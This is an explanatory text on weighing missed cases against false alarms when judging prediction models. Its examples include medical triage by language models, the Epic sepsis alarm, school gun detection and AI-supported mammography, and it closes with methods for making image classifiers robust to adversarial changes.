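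The curve stops at 20% because Vickers and colleagues consider it unreasonable to require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. At thresholds below about 2% or 3%, giving everyone a biopsy is slightly better than using the model. A threshold that low would be hard to defend for a painful procedure that can cause sepsis, but it might be reasonable for a skin biopsy. Over the rest of the range, the model has the highest net benefit, so a doctor with a 5% threshold and a doctor with a 15% threshold can both use it without agreeing on how harmful a miss is.

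Vickers and colleagues also argue that someone who has to choose now should take the option with the highest expected benefit, even if its lead is not statistically significant. They give the example of a person hurrying home, who should take whichever of two bus routes has the shorter average time in past records. This advice is sound when both options are equally easy to adopt, but less convincing when a hospital would have to replace a working system, because an apparent gain in a small test may disappear in use.

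### Averaging over a plausible range

Decision curves show clearly which model to choose when one is best throughout the range. When the curves cross, a single score would help. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected to using the Brier score for this in 2017 because it averages over cost ratios that no doctor would consider, such as an unnecessary biopsy being nine times as bad as a missed cancer.

Flores and colleagues accept the objection but draw a different conclusion, that one should average only over the plausible ratios. They simulated a million cases in the same way as Assel and colleagues and compared several hypothetical tests. A test does better with a higher net benefit or a lower Brier score.

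| Test | Brier score, all ratios | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score, 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Well calibrated | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Highly specific | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Everyone positive | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The ordinary Brier score ranks the highly specific test first, although that test has the lowest net benefit of the four options at a 5% threshold. When the score is limited to thresholds from 5% to 20%, the highly sensitive test ranks first. Calling everyone positive ranks last on the limited score because it does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%, and the score covers the whole range.

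The limited score is easy to calculate. For a range from *a* to *b*, first raise every probability below *a* to *a*, and lower every probability above *b* to *b*. This discards only differences that cannot affect a decision. If every plausible threshold lies below 3%, a patient at 10% and a patient at 60% will both receive treatment. Then

*average expected cost from a to b = (B₁ − B₂) ÷ (2 × (b − a))*

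where B₁ is the Brier score of the adjusted probabilities. B₂ is the score that a perfect model would get after the same adjustment, which would have turned its answers of 0 and 1 into *a* and *b*.

Flores and colleagues tried the method on tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. Doctors recommend it above a certain risk, which is 1.66% in one long-standing guideline and 2% in other publications, while the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends 3%. The researchers compared two standard statistical models with two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. One version was trained with an internal threshold of 2%. It had the worst Brier score over all cost ratios, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the other three models, but the best score for thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, about 18% lower than the others'.

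The ranking stayed the same when the researchers moved the limits moderately, but it reversed as the range widened towards 0 to 1, so the choice of limits can affect which model wins. Averaging also requires a choice about how to weight the ratios inside the range. The Brier version weights equal steps in *c* equally, while a version based on log loss weights equal steps in log-odds equally, and so gives more weight to the lower ratios in a range like this one. Both versions favour the same model over 1.66% to 3%, but their weights would differ much more over a range from 0.1% to 20%.

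### When prevalence changes

A model's costs also depend on where it is used. Suppose the screening programme moves to a region with fewer cases, and the model still catches 90% of them and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy people. With 58 cases in 10,000 people instead of 100, the model costs about as much as always answering "no", and with fewer than 58 it costs more.

Adjusting the probabilities avoids this. Elkan proved a formula for the adjustment, which is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

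*new odds = old odds × (odds of the new prevalence ÷ odds of the old prevalence)*

Developers often train medical models on data in which the disease is far more common than in real clinics. If half of the people in the training data had the disease but only 1% of patients do, a score of 0.84 corresponds to a real probability of about 5%. Applying the threshold of 0.05 directly to the scores would raise alarms for people whose real probability was as low as 0.05%. This conversion assumes that scores for people with the disease are distributed the same way in the training data and the clinic, and that the same is true for people without it. It would fail if, for example, the clinic saw patients at an earlier stage of the disease.

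When the new prevalence is uncertain, adjusting to a single value is not enough. In the companion paper *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) fix the cost ratio and average a model's net benefit over a range of prevalences. They give equal weight to equal steps in log-odds, because prevalence can differ between populations by a factor of ten or more. For a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, this puts about half of the weight below 1 in 1,000, whereas weighting equal steps in prevalence equally would put only about a tenth there.

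They illustrate why this matters with predictions of which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The ROC area was noticeably better for African American patients than for white patients, but when they compared the two groups at equal prevalence, accuracy was consistently lower for African American patients. The model ranked these patients well but gave them badly calibrated probabilities, while its probabilities for white patients were almost perfectly calibrated. Flores and colleagues acknowledge in the companion paper that the public data contain too few African American patients who died to support a general conclusion. The example still shows that a group can have the better ROC area and receive worse decisions.

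Another limit of the method is that it treats the cost ratio as known, because averaging over uncertain costs and uncertain prevalence together produces formulas that the researchers consider too opaque to use in practice.

### Costs that are unknown, disputed or personal

The most common objection to weighing error costs is that nobody knows them. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast irradiation, states that the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Vickers and colleagues reply that a model is useless for decisions without a threshold. No one can act on a risk of 40% without knowing whether that is high or low. Anyone who chooses a threshold also chooses a cost ratio, even if they don't mean to.

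The rule needs only the ratio of two costs, and sometimes medical facts supply most of that ratio. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the drug's benefit equals its harm for a patient whose risk is 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. The only value judgement in this calculation is how bad the side effect is compared with a heart attack.

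*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) lists as an advantage that the method needs no outside data on costs or preferences. This is true of plotting the curve, but drawing a conclusion from it still requires someone to decide which thresholds are reasonable, which is a judgement about costs.

A range of ratios is useful when the exact ratio is unknown. In the screening example, a health service may not know whether a miss is as bad as 15 false alarms or 200. It does not need to find out, because the model is the best of the three options across that range. If the service thinks the ratio could be as low as 5, the range includes the break-even point of 11, and it has to learn more about the error costs before it can choose.

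Disagreement about error costs is harder to handle than uncertainty about them. Flores and colleagues use the example of prostate cancer, where a missed case can lead to death and unnecessary treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. Patients may agree about the value of survival but disagree about how bad life with the side effects would be. Averaging net benefit over a range of thresholds treats this disagreement as if it were uncertainty about a single number. If half the patients would want treatment at a risk of 3% and the other half only at 18%, the model with the best average may not be the best for either half. The decision curve at least shows this, because it gives the net benefit at each threshold separately.

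The average also rests on the assumption that a miss is equally bad for everyone and only the burden of treatment varies, which Flores and colleagues name as a limitation. In practice, the harm of a miss varies too. Vickers and colleagues contrast a patient with school-age children, who wants to find any lethal cancer while it is curable, with an older patient whose doctor doubts that early detection would help.

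When costs differ from case to case and someone can estimate them, the threshold can differ as well. Elkan's example is a bank that has to approve or refuse credit card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. These figures give a different threshold for each amount:

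| Payment | Refuse if the probability of fraud is above |
|---|---|
| $10 | 40% |
| $100 | 15% |
| $1,000 | 4% |

The bank should therefore refuse some large payments that are very probably legitimate and approve small ones that are much more suspicious. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare*, announced further work with Bianca Zadrozny on cases where the costs are also unknown in advance, so a program has to estimate both the cost and the probability for each new case.

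Personal thresholds work only if the model reports its probability rather than just a "yes" or "no". The probability also has to be right near each person's threshold. If all patients have thresholds near 5%, predicting 60% when the true risk is 40% harms no one, but if their thresholds range from 3% to 20%, the model has to be well calibrated across that whole range. If a small change in the input moves a patient's score from 4% to 12%, doctors and patients whose thresholds lie between those figures would decide differently.

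## Missed cases and false alarms in medicine and security

A flip rate is a poor guide to harm unless we also know which way each answer changed. In the screening example, 100 of 10,000 people have a disease, and a miss does as much harm as 19 false alarms. Suppose the clinic installs a new scanner, and the model's answers flip from "yes" to "no" for 72 people, nine with the disease and 63 without it. The table compares this with the reverse, in which answers flip from "no" to "yes" for the same numbers of sick and healthy people.

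| | Original | 72 flips to "no" | 72 flips to "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| False alarms | 990 | 927 | 1,053 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| Total cost | 1,180 | 1,288 | 1,072 |

Either way, 99.28% of the answers stay the same. But the flips to "no" raise both accuracy and cost, and the flips to "yes" lower both. In units of one false alarm,

*change in cost = 19 × (new misses − new catches) + (new false alarms − false alarms removed)*

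The flips to "no" added 9 misses and removed 63 false alarms. Because each miss counts as much as 19 false alarms, they raised the total cost by 19 × 9 − 63, or the equivalent of 108 false alarms. To lower the cost, they would have had to remove more than 19 false alarms for each new miss, but they removed only seven. Of the people whose result changed to "no", 12.5% had the disease, well above the 5% threshold.

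Flips in one direction are sometimes easy to repair. If the new scanner lowers every score by the same amount, lowering the threshold by that amount restores all the original answers, but no single threshold can do so if the scanner raises some scores and lowers others. Counting flips to "yes" and to "no" separately is therefore useful, even before anyone knows which answers are right.

### Medical advice that changes with the wording

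*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless changes to a patient's message would lead language models to recommend less care. The researchers took just over 200 messages, some from a Reddit forum and some addressed to cancer doctors, and altered each in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and a medical model called Palmyra-Med each answered every version three times. The smaller Llama then recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or other medical resource.

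The researchers subtracted the rate at which advice changed between repeated runs on the same message, to allow for chance. The table gives some of the remaining effects in percentage points, averaged over the four models. The last three columns include only reductions in care that were wrong according to clinicians' answers, which were available for 60% to 80% of the messages.

| Change to the message | Any change in advice on managing at home | Wrong advice to manage at home | Wrong advice against a visit | Wrong advice against a test |
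|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

Flip rates and harmful flips do not rise and fall together. Typing errors changed the advice on managing at home more often than lowercase letters did, but caused less than half as many wrong reductions in care. (The 0.7, 1.1 and −0.1 could be due to chance.)

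Gourabathina and colleagues also report that overall accuracy on these questions did not change, so other flips must have corrected about as many errors. For example, some patients may have stopped receiving advice to seek unnecessary care. They do not count the corrections by type, so nobody can work out the net harm. In the abstract they emphasise reduced care, but in the discussion they say they aimed to show that answers change, not that they reliably change in a particular direction.

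After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the rate of wrong recommendations was also about 7 points higher for women than for men. In a separate test on some 1,300 cases, in which models had to name the disease, accuracy did fall, by about 7 points on average. Errors in that test can't be sorted into wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers, because a wrong diagnosis may be more or less dangerous than the correct one.

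Language models wrote four of the nine kinds of alteration, and one of the tested models judged the replies, so some of the apparent changes in the replies may come from poor rewriting or misread replies. Uncertain language is the hardest alteration to call harmless, because a patient who "might have" a symptom has given the doctor slightly different information.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tests how rewording questions affects models' answers, but it does not report how often the changes led to too little or too much care. The study gave five older models 100 multiple-choice medical questions from MedMCQA, then replaced terms with synonyms or rearranged the sentences. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to about 96% with synonyms and 93–95% with rearranged sentences. The paper's conclusion calls these figures accuracy, but its formula divides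 valid responses by all responses, and a valid response can still be wrong. The paper gives one example of a harmful change, in which rearranging a case changed the answer from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs.

### Comparing the models with physicians

A change in a model's advice is easier to judge if physicians have seen the same rewritten message. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) introduced this comparison, and *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expanded it to 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases. Ten physicians gave 7,356 sets of judgements, and five models gave about 226,000 responses. The correct answer was the majority vote of three physicians on the original version, and no physician saw two versions of the same case.

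This time the models erred mostly toward too much care. Most recommended unnecessary visits, tests or treatment more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the message often made this worse. However, Qwen2.5-32B sometimes failed to recommend needed care after a rewrite, and DeepSeek-R1-32B often made both kinds of error.

Accuracy hides some of this excess care. Llama-3.3-70B was right about whether a patient needed a visit 89.5% of the time, not far below the physicians' 94.0%. But its balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was only 68.6%, compared with 92.5% for the physicians. Always giving the more common answer would have been about 85% accurate. These figures imply that Llama was right on at least 98% of the larger class and fewer than 40% of the smaller one. Most patients in the test probably needed a visit, in which case Llama also sent about six in ten of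 those who didn't need one to a clinician.

The next table shows accuracy on the Reddit posts, averaged over the three questions, before and after GPT-4o made the language more colourful by adding words such as "really" and "very".

| | Original | Colourful | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | 83.1% | −5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 79.8% | −10.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1% | 80.8% | −5.3 |
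| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8% | 71.4% | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2% | 61.2% | −12.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5% | 64.2% | −5.3 |

Llama and MedGemma lost barely more than the physicians did. However, the physicians' own votes on the original posts determined the correct answers, which made it easier for them to score well on those posts. This partly explains their loss, so they were probably steadier than the table suggests.

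The researchers repeated the analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for both versions. On these cases, GPT-4o lost an average of 3.6 points across all the rewrites and Qwen lost 13.0, so changed medical content does not explain all the flips. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this is weak evidence that they were consistent, because the researchers had removed the cases where the physicians' majority answer changed.

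The same kind of rewrite can lead models to recommend too much care or too little. In one message about stomach pain, more hesitant wording led all five models to recommend a test that the physicians thought unnecessary. In another, from a cancer patient with a week of painful swallowing, the same change led four of the five to drop both the visit and the test that the physicians wanted.

The 2025 and 2026 studies may have found effects in opposite overall directions because they tested different models or because they used different methods. The 2025 study had a small model interpret free-form replies and looked specifically for reduced care, while the 2026 study asked for "yes" or "no" and measured both kinds of error. A hospital can't assume that either direction will apply to the model it uses.

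### A consumer product with both errors

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice directly to the public, in January 2026. The next month, *Nature Medicine* published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which tested the system on 60 cases written by clinicians. Each case appeared under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The system recognised stroke and severe allergic reactions as emergencies, but in 52% of emergency cases it recommended care that was not urgent enough. For some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours.

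Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that the system also erred in the other direction, sending roughly 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor. A patient whose emergency it underestimates may die, while needless appointments burden clinics and healthy people. Making all its advice more urgent would reduce underestimated emergencies but send more non-urgent cases to a doctor, so changing the threshold alone can't fix both errors.

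When family or friends played down the symptoms, recommendations shifted toward less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). That would raise a 10% chance to about 57%. The patient's race and gender had no significant effect. A relative's opinion may be more relevant than a typing error, because relatives may know how the patient usually behaves, but it should not outweigh signs of respiratory failure.

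Input sensitivity does not explain all the missed emergencies. In one case, the system described the danger of early respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait.

### The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, built a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

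Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked its scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7%. Patient Safety Solutions summarises the errors: the model missed 67% of sepsis cases, raised false alarms for 17% of the other patients, and was right in only 12% of its alerts. Those rates imply roughly these counts:

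| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 840 | 6,100 |
| No alert | 1,710 | 29,800 |

The model's accuracy was therefore about 80%, while a system that never raised an alert would have scored 93%. As in the screening example, lower accuracy alone does not show that the model is worse than having no alerts. It raised about seven false alarms for each case it caught, so using it would be better than having no alerts if a missed case were more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm, which is a low threshold for a condition that often kills.

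This calculation is too generous, though, because it credits the model for every case it caught, and an alert is of little use if a doctor has already started treatment. According to McKnight's Senior Living, Wong and colleagues therefore also compared the alerts with existing care, using timely antibiotics as the measure.

The model's main fault was that it predicted sepsis poorly. Wong and colleagues found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, far below what Epic had reported; guessing would score 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught more sepsis but added to an already large number of false alarms. The two evaluations differ partly because they defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered imprecise and not clinically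 meaningful.

Results also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 for the model's first version. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. With more such patients, these hospitals also had more to lose from missed cases.

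None of this demonstrates input sensitivity. The first version was a regression model with fixed weights, not a neural network. Wong and colleagues compared its scores with what happened to patients. Measuring input sensitivity would require making harmless changes to patient records, such as rounding a temperature differently, and counting how many alerts changed.

Small fluctuations could still matter, because the model scores each patient repeatedly and many evaluations use the highest score of the stay. Suppose a patient without sepsis has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold each time. After 50 independent scores, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The true figure would be lower because real scores from one patient resemble each other, but each additional score is still another chance for a false alarm.

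In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees and is trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found areas under the ROC curve from 0.82 to 0.92, a large improvement in ranking patients. But few of its alerts were true, staff still faced a heavy load of them, and results still varied between institutions. The study recommends that hospitals test the model locally and silence some alerts. This will also silence some true alerts unless hospitals choose carefully which ones to silence.

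### Gun detection in schools

Gun-detection software examines video from a school's cameras and alerts staff when it finds a possible weapon. In 2025, systems from one company, Omnilert, made opposite errors at two schools. In January, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student, and the system raised no alarm for his gun. School officials said the gun had not been close enough to the cameras. In October, the system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. Security staff cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this and asked for help, and police handcuffed and searched the boy.

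The public accounts of these incidents give no rate for either error. A miss rate requires a count of the guns that came into view, and a false alarm rate requires a count of all alerts and hours of video. The incidents also do not show input sensitivity. Officials attributed the Antioch miss to distance and camera position. At Kenwood, a tester could check whether the mistake depended on a trivial detail by running the software on the frames just before and after the alert, or on slightly shifted copies.

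Guns are so rare in schools that even an excellent detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a district has 1,000 cameras and each raises one false alarm every 1,000 school days. The district would get one false alarm each school day, or about 180 a year. If a gun comes into view once every five years, there will be about 900 false alarms for each real gun. Acting on every alert is worthwhile only if missing the gun is more than 900 times as bad as one false alarm.

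The answer depends on what action follows an alarm. A false alarm does very little harm if someone glances at a picture and dismisses it, so a ratio far above 900 is easy to defend. It does much more harm if armed officers confront a teenager. Students suffer that harm, and a missed gun endangers them too. The threshold for showing a picture to staff should therefore be much lower than the threshold for calling the police.

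### Breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which measured both missed cancers and false alarms in actual screening. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

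The missed cases in this trial are interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues define as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last round. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The false alarm rate was the same in both groups. According to epocrates, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, or about 15 false alarms per 1,000 such women.

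ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That is the difference between 1.76 and 1.55, but the trial set out to show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, and it showed that. The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 interval cancers. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 between two counts of that size, so a difference of 11 does not establish a reduction.

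The evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers is stronger. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) gives earlier results from the trial, in which AI increased cancer detection by 29% and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Recall without AI was 73.8%. Combined with the interval cancer rates, these figures imply that screening found about 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 6.4 with it, and that recall with AI was about 80%.

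The additional 1.4 cancers per 1,000 far exceed the 0.2 drop in interval cancers. The next screening would probably have found some of the others, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others may never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer raises recall because it counts as a caught case, but the woman undergoes treatment she did not need. Interval cancers are therefore a better measure of harmful misses than recall is. The false alarm rate does not capture overtreatment either, because these women do have cancer.

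The trial did not test input sensitivity. A slightly different exposure might change a mammogram's risk score enough to change whether one radiologist or two read it, and the published error rates do not show how often that would happen. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the results apply to radiologists using the software, not to the software alone.

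## Making models less sensitive, and what it costs

If a slightly different exposure changes a mammogram's risk score, the developer can retrain the model so that exposure matters less, or the clinic can run the existing model on several versions of each image and combine the scores. Both take extra computation. Retraining can also lower accuracy or make the model insensitive to differences that a radiologist would consider important.

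### Training on altered photos

Augmentation is the simplest kind of retraining. The developer shifts, crops or darkens the training photos at random, keeps their labels, and trains as usual. In 2019, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues extended this method in *AugMix*. They made two altered copies of each photo by blending several random chains of operations, such as rotating it and reducing its number of colours. They penalised the network for mislabelling the original and for giving the original and its two copies different class probabilities.

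This reduced ResNet50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 80.6% to 68.4%, even though the researchers left out operations that resemble the test's corruptions. On sequences of gradually changing photos, the flip rate relative to AlexNet's fell from 57.2% to 37.4%. The network also made slightly fewer errors on ordinary photos, so the main drawback was having to process three versions of every photo during training.

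Augmentation may not protect a model against changes that differ from those in training. The networks that Azulay and Weiss tested had trained on randomly placed crops, and a one-pixel shift still changed many of the labels they assigned. For small shifts, choosing the same crop every time works better and needs no retraining.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training replaces the random alterations with the most damaging ones. It uses the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. The developer looks for the weights *w* that solve

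*min over w of the average over photos of [max over δ of loss(x + δ, y)]*

where *x* is a photo, *y* its correct label, and δ any change within a stated limit, such as 4/255 for each pixel value. The inner maximum is the worst that an opponent could do to the current network, and the outer minimum makes that worst case as mild as possible.

Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, so developers approximate it. They calculate how the loss responds to each pixel value, move every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and pull back any that have passed the limit. After a few repetitions, they adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered photo. Each repetition takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so a three-step search roughly quadruples the computation needed for training. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a one-step search,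 and in 2018 Madry and colleagues made the repeated version standard.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four ImageNet networks trained with a three-step search and a limit of 4/255. The table shows their percentage accuracy on 1,000 photos. The last two rows show worst-case accuracy as estimated by a 100-step search and by AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

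| | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, in millions of weights | 44.5 | 86.6 | 197.8 | 196.5 |
| Unaltered photos | 71.0 | 74.7 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| 100-step search | 46.5 | 52.2 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| AutoAttack | 42.2 | 49.7 | 60.1 | 62.3 |

Conventional training usually leaves worst-case accuracy near zero, so the gain is large. The two largest networks did best on every measure, and the smallest, ResNet-101, did worst. But ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule, so size may not explain the whole difference. These figures don't apply to shifted or foggy photos, because shifts and fog usually change many pixels by more than 4/255.

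### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training offers no proof that an answer will hold, and the guarantee from a network's Lipschitz constant is usually too weak to be useful. Randomized smoothing gives a stronger one. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed how to apply it to ImageNet networks in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The user makes many copies of a photo, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them, and takes the most common label as the answer. With two classes, no change shorter than this radius can alter that answer:

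*radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p* is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function from Ford and colleagues' formula. If σ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. The user must estimate *p* from a sample. If 688 noisy copies all get the same label, the user can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.99.

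For a linear classifier, Ford and colleagues' formula gives the exact distance to the nearest error. With smoothing, the same formula gives a guaranteed safe distance for any network, because a flat boundary is the worst case. Changing the photo moves the cloud of noisy copies. The share of copies with the other label grows fastest if those copies all lie beyond a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards it. Even then, the winning label keeps its majority until the photo has moved a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*). This distance is also safe with more than two classes, though the true safe distance may be larger.

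The network becomes less accurate because it has to classify very noisy photos. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ResNet50 on ImageNet, where "certified" means the answer was right and the guarantee reached at least the stated distance.

| Noise σ | Right on the original | Certified to 0.5 | Certified to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% |

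An ordinary ResNet50 is about 76% accurate. Smoothing is also slow to use. Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each photo to calculate its certificate.

A radius of 1.16 covers only small changes. If a change of that size is spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a small colour photo, each number changes by 0.003, which is less than one step in an 8-bit image file. Turning a single black pixel white changes three numbers by 1 each, a distance of √3, or 1.73, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Most shifts, rotations and changes in lighting are far outside the radius. The guarantee also applies only to the combined answer, not to a single run of the network, and that answer can be certified even when it is wrong. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on *p* may be wrong for up to one photo in a thousand.

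### Defences that only looked strong

Without a certificate, a tester can only attack a network and count how many attacks fail. An attack may fail because the decision boundary is far away or because the search is poor. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before the network receives it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow, even though larger changes within the limit may still flip the answer.

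Many published defences succeeded because of this effect. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference and found that seven relied on it. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Designers then began to test their defences with attacks tailored to them, but not always well. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen newer defences that had been tested this way and defeated them all.

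Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to make weak testing less likely. It runs four attacks in turn and has no settings for the tester to choose. Some of the attacks use the network's gradients, while another uses only its outputs, so hiding the gradients is not enough to pass. *RobustBench*, the 2021 paper on a public leaderboard of the same name, reports that almost all the worst-case accuracies rechecked with AutoAttack fell. The leaderboard's maintainers also invite tailored attacks, especially on models whose robustness AutoAttack may have overestimated.

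Those extra attacks still matter. The table shows RobustBench's two highest entries for CIFAR-10, as of April 2026, and for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. An attack may change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Photos | Model | Accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
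| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | The same with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse adds an operation to an adversarially trained network. It seemed to add about two points of robustness under AutoAttack, but under a stronger attack, both MeanSparse versions were slightly less robust than the networks they were built on.

Thorough testing also takes a lot of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) notes that finding one damaging change takes dozens of runs through the network. To save computation, it used three attacks on a quarter of the test photos, and its accuracies came out about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. That error is small, but it is as large as the gap between some neighbouring leaderboard entries.

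The leaderboard may not reflect the latest research. The leaders in the table date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest model Bunzel found on the leaderboard in July 2026 was also from 2024. According to RobustBench's project page, it is still unclear after more than 3,000 papers which approaches really work.

### Whether robustness must reduce accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2018 that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. Their toy model has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the correct class 95% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. Each of the many weak features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted very slightly towards the correct class.

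Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 or −0.03 depending on the class. Each one alone indicates the right class only 51.2% of the time, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. If an opponent shifts every feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, the weak features' means change sign and their average is right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an opponent.

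No classifier can avoid the conflict between these two results. After the attack, an input from class +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that lean towards −1. An unaltered input from class −1 looks exactly the same in the 5% of cases where its strong feature is misleading. To be very accurate on unaltered inputs, a classifier has to answer −1 here, but to withstand the attack it has to answer +1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that

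*worst-case accuracy ≤ (0.95 ÷ 0.05) × error rate on unaltered inputs*

An error rate of 1% therefore limits worst-case accuracy to 19%.

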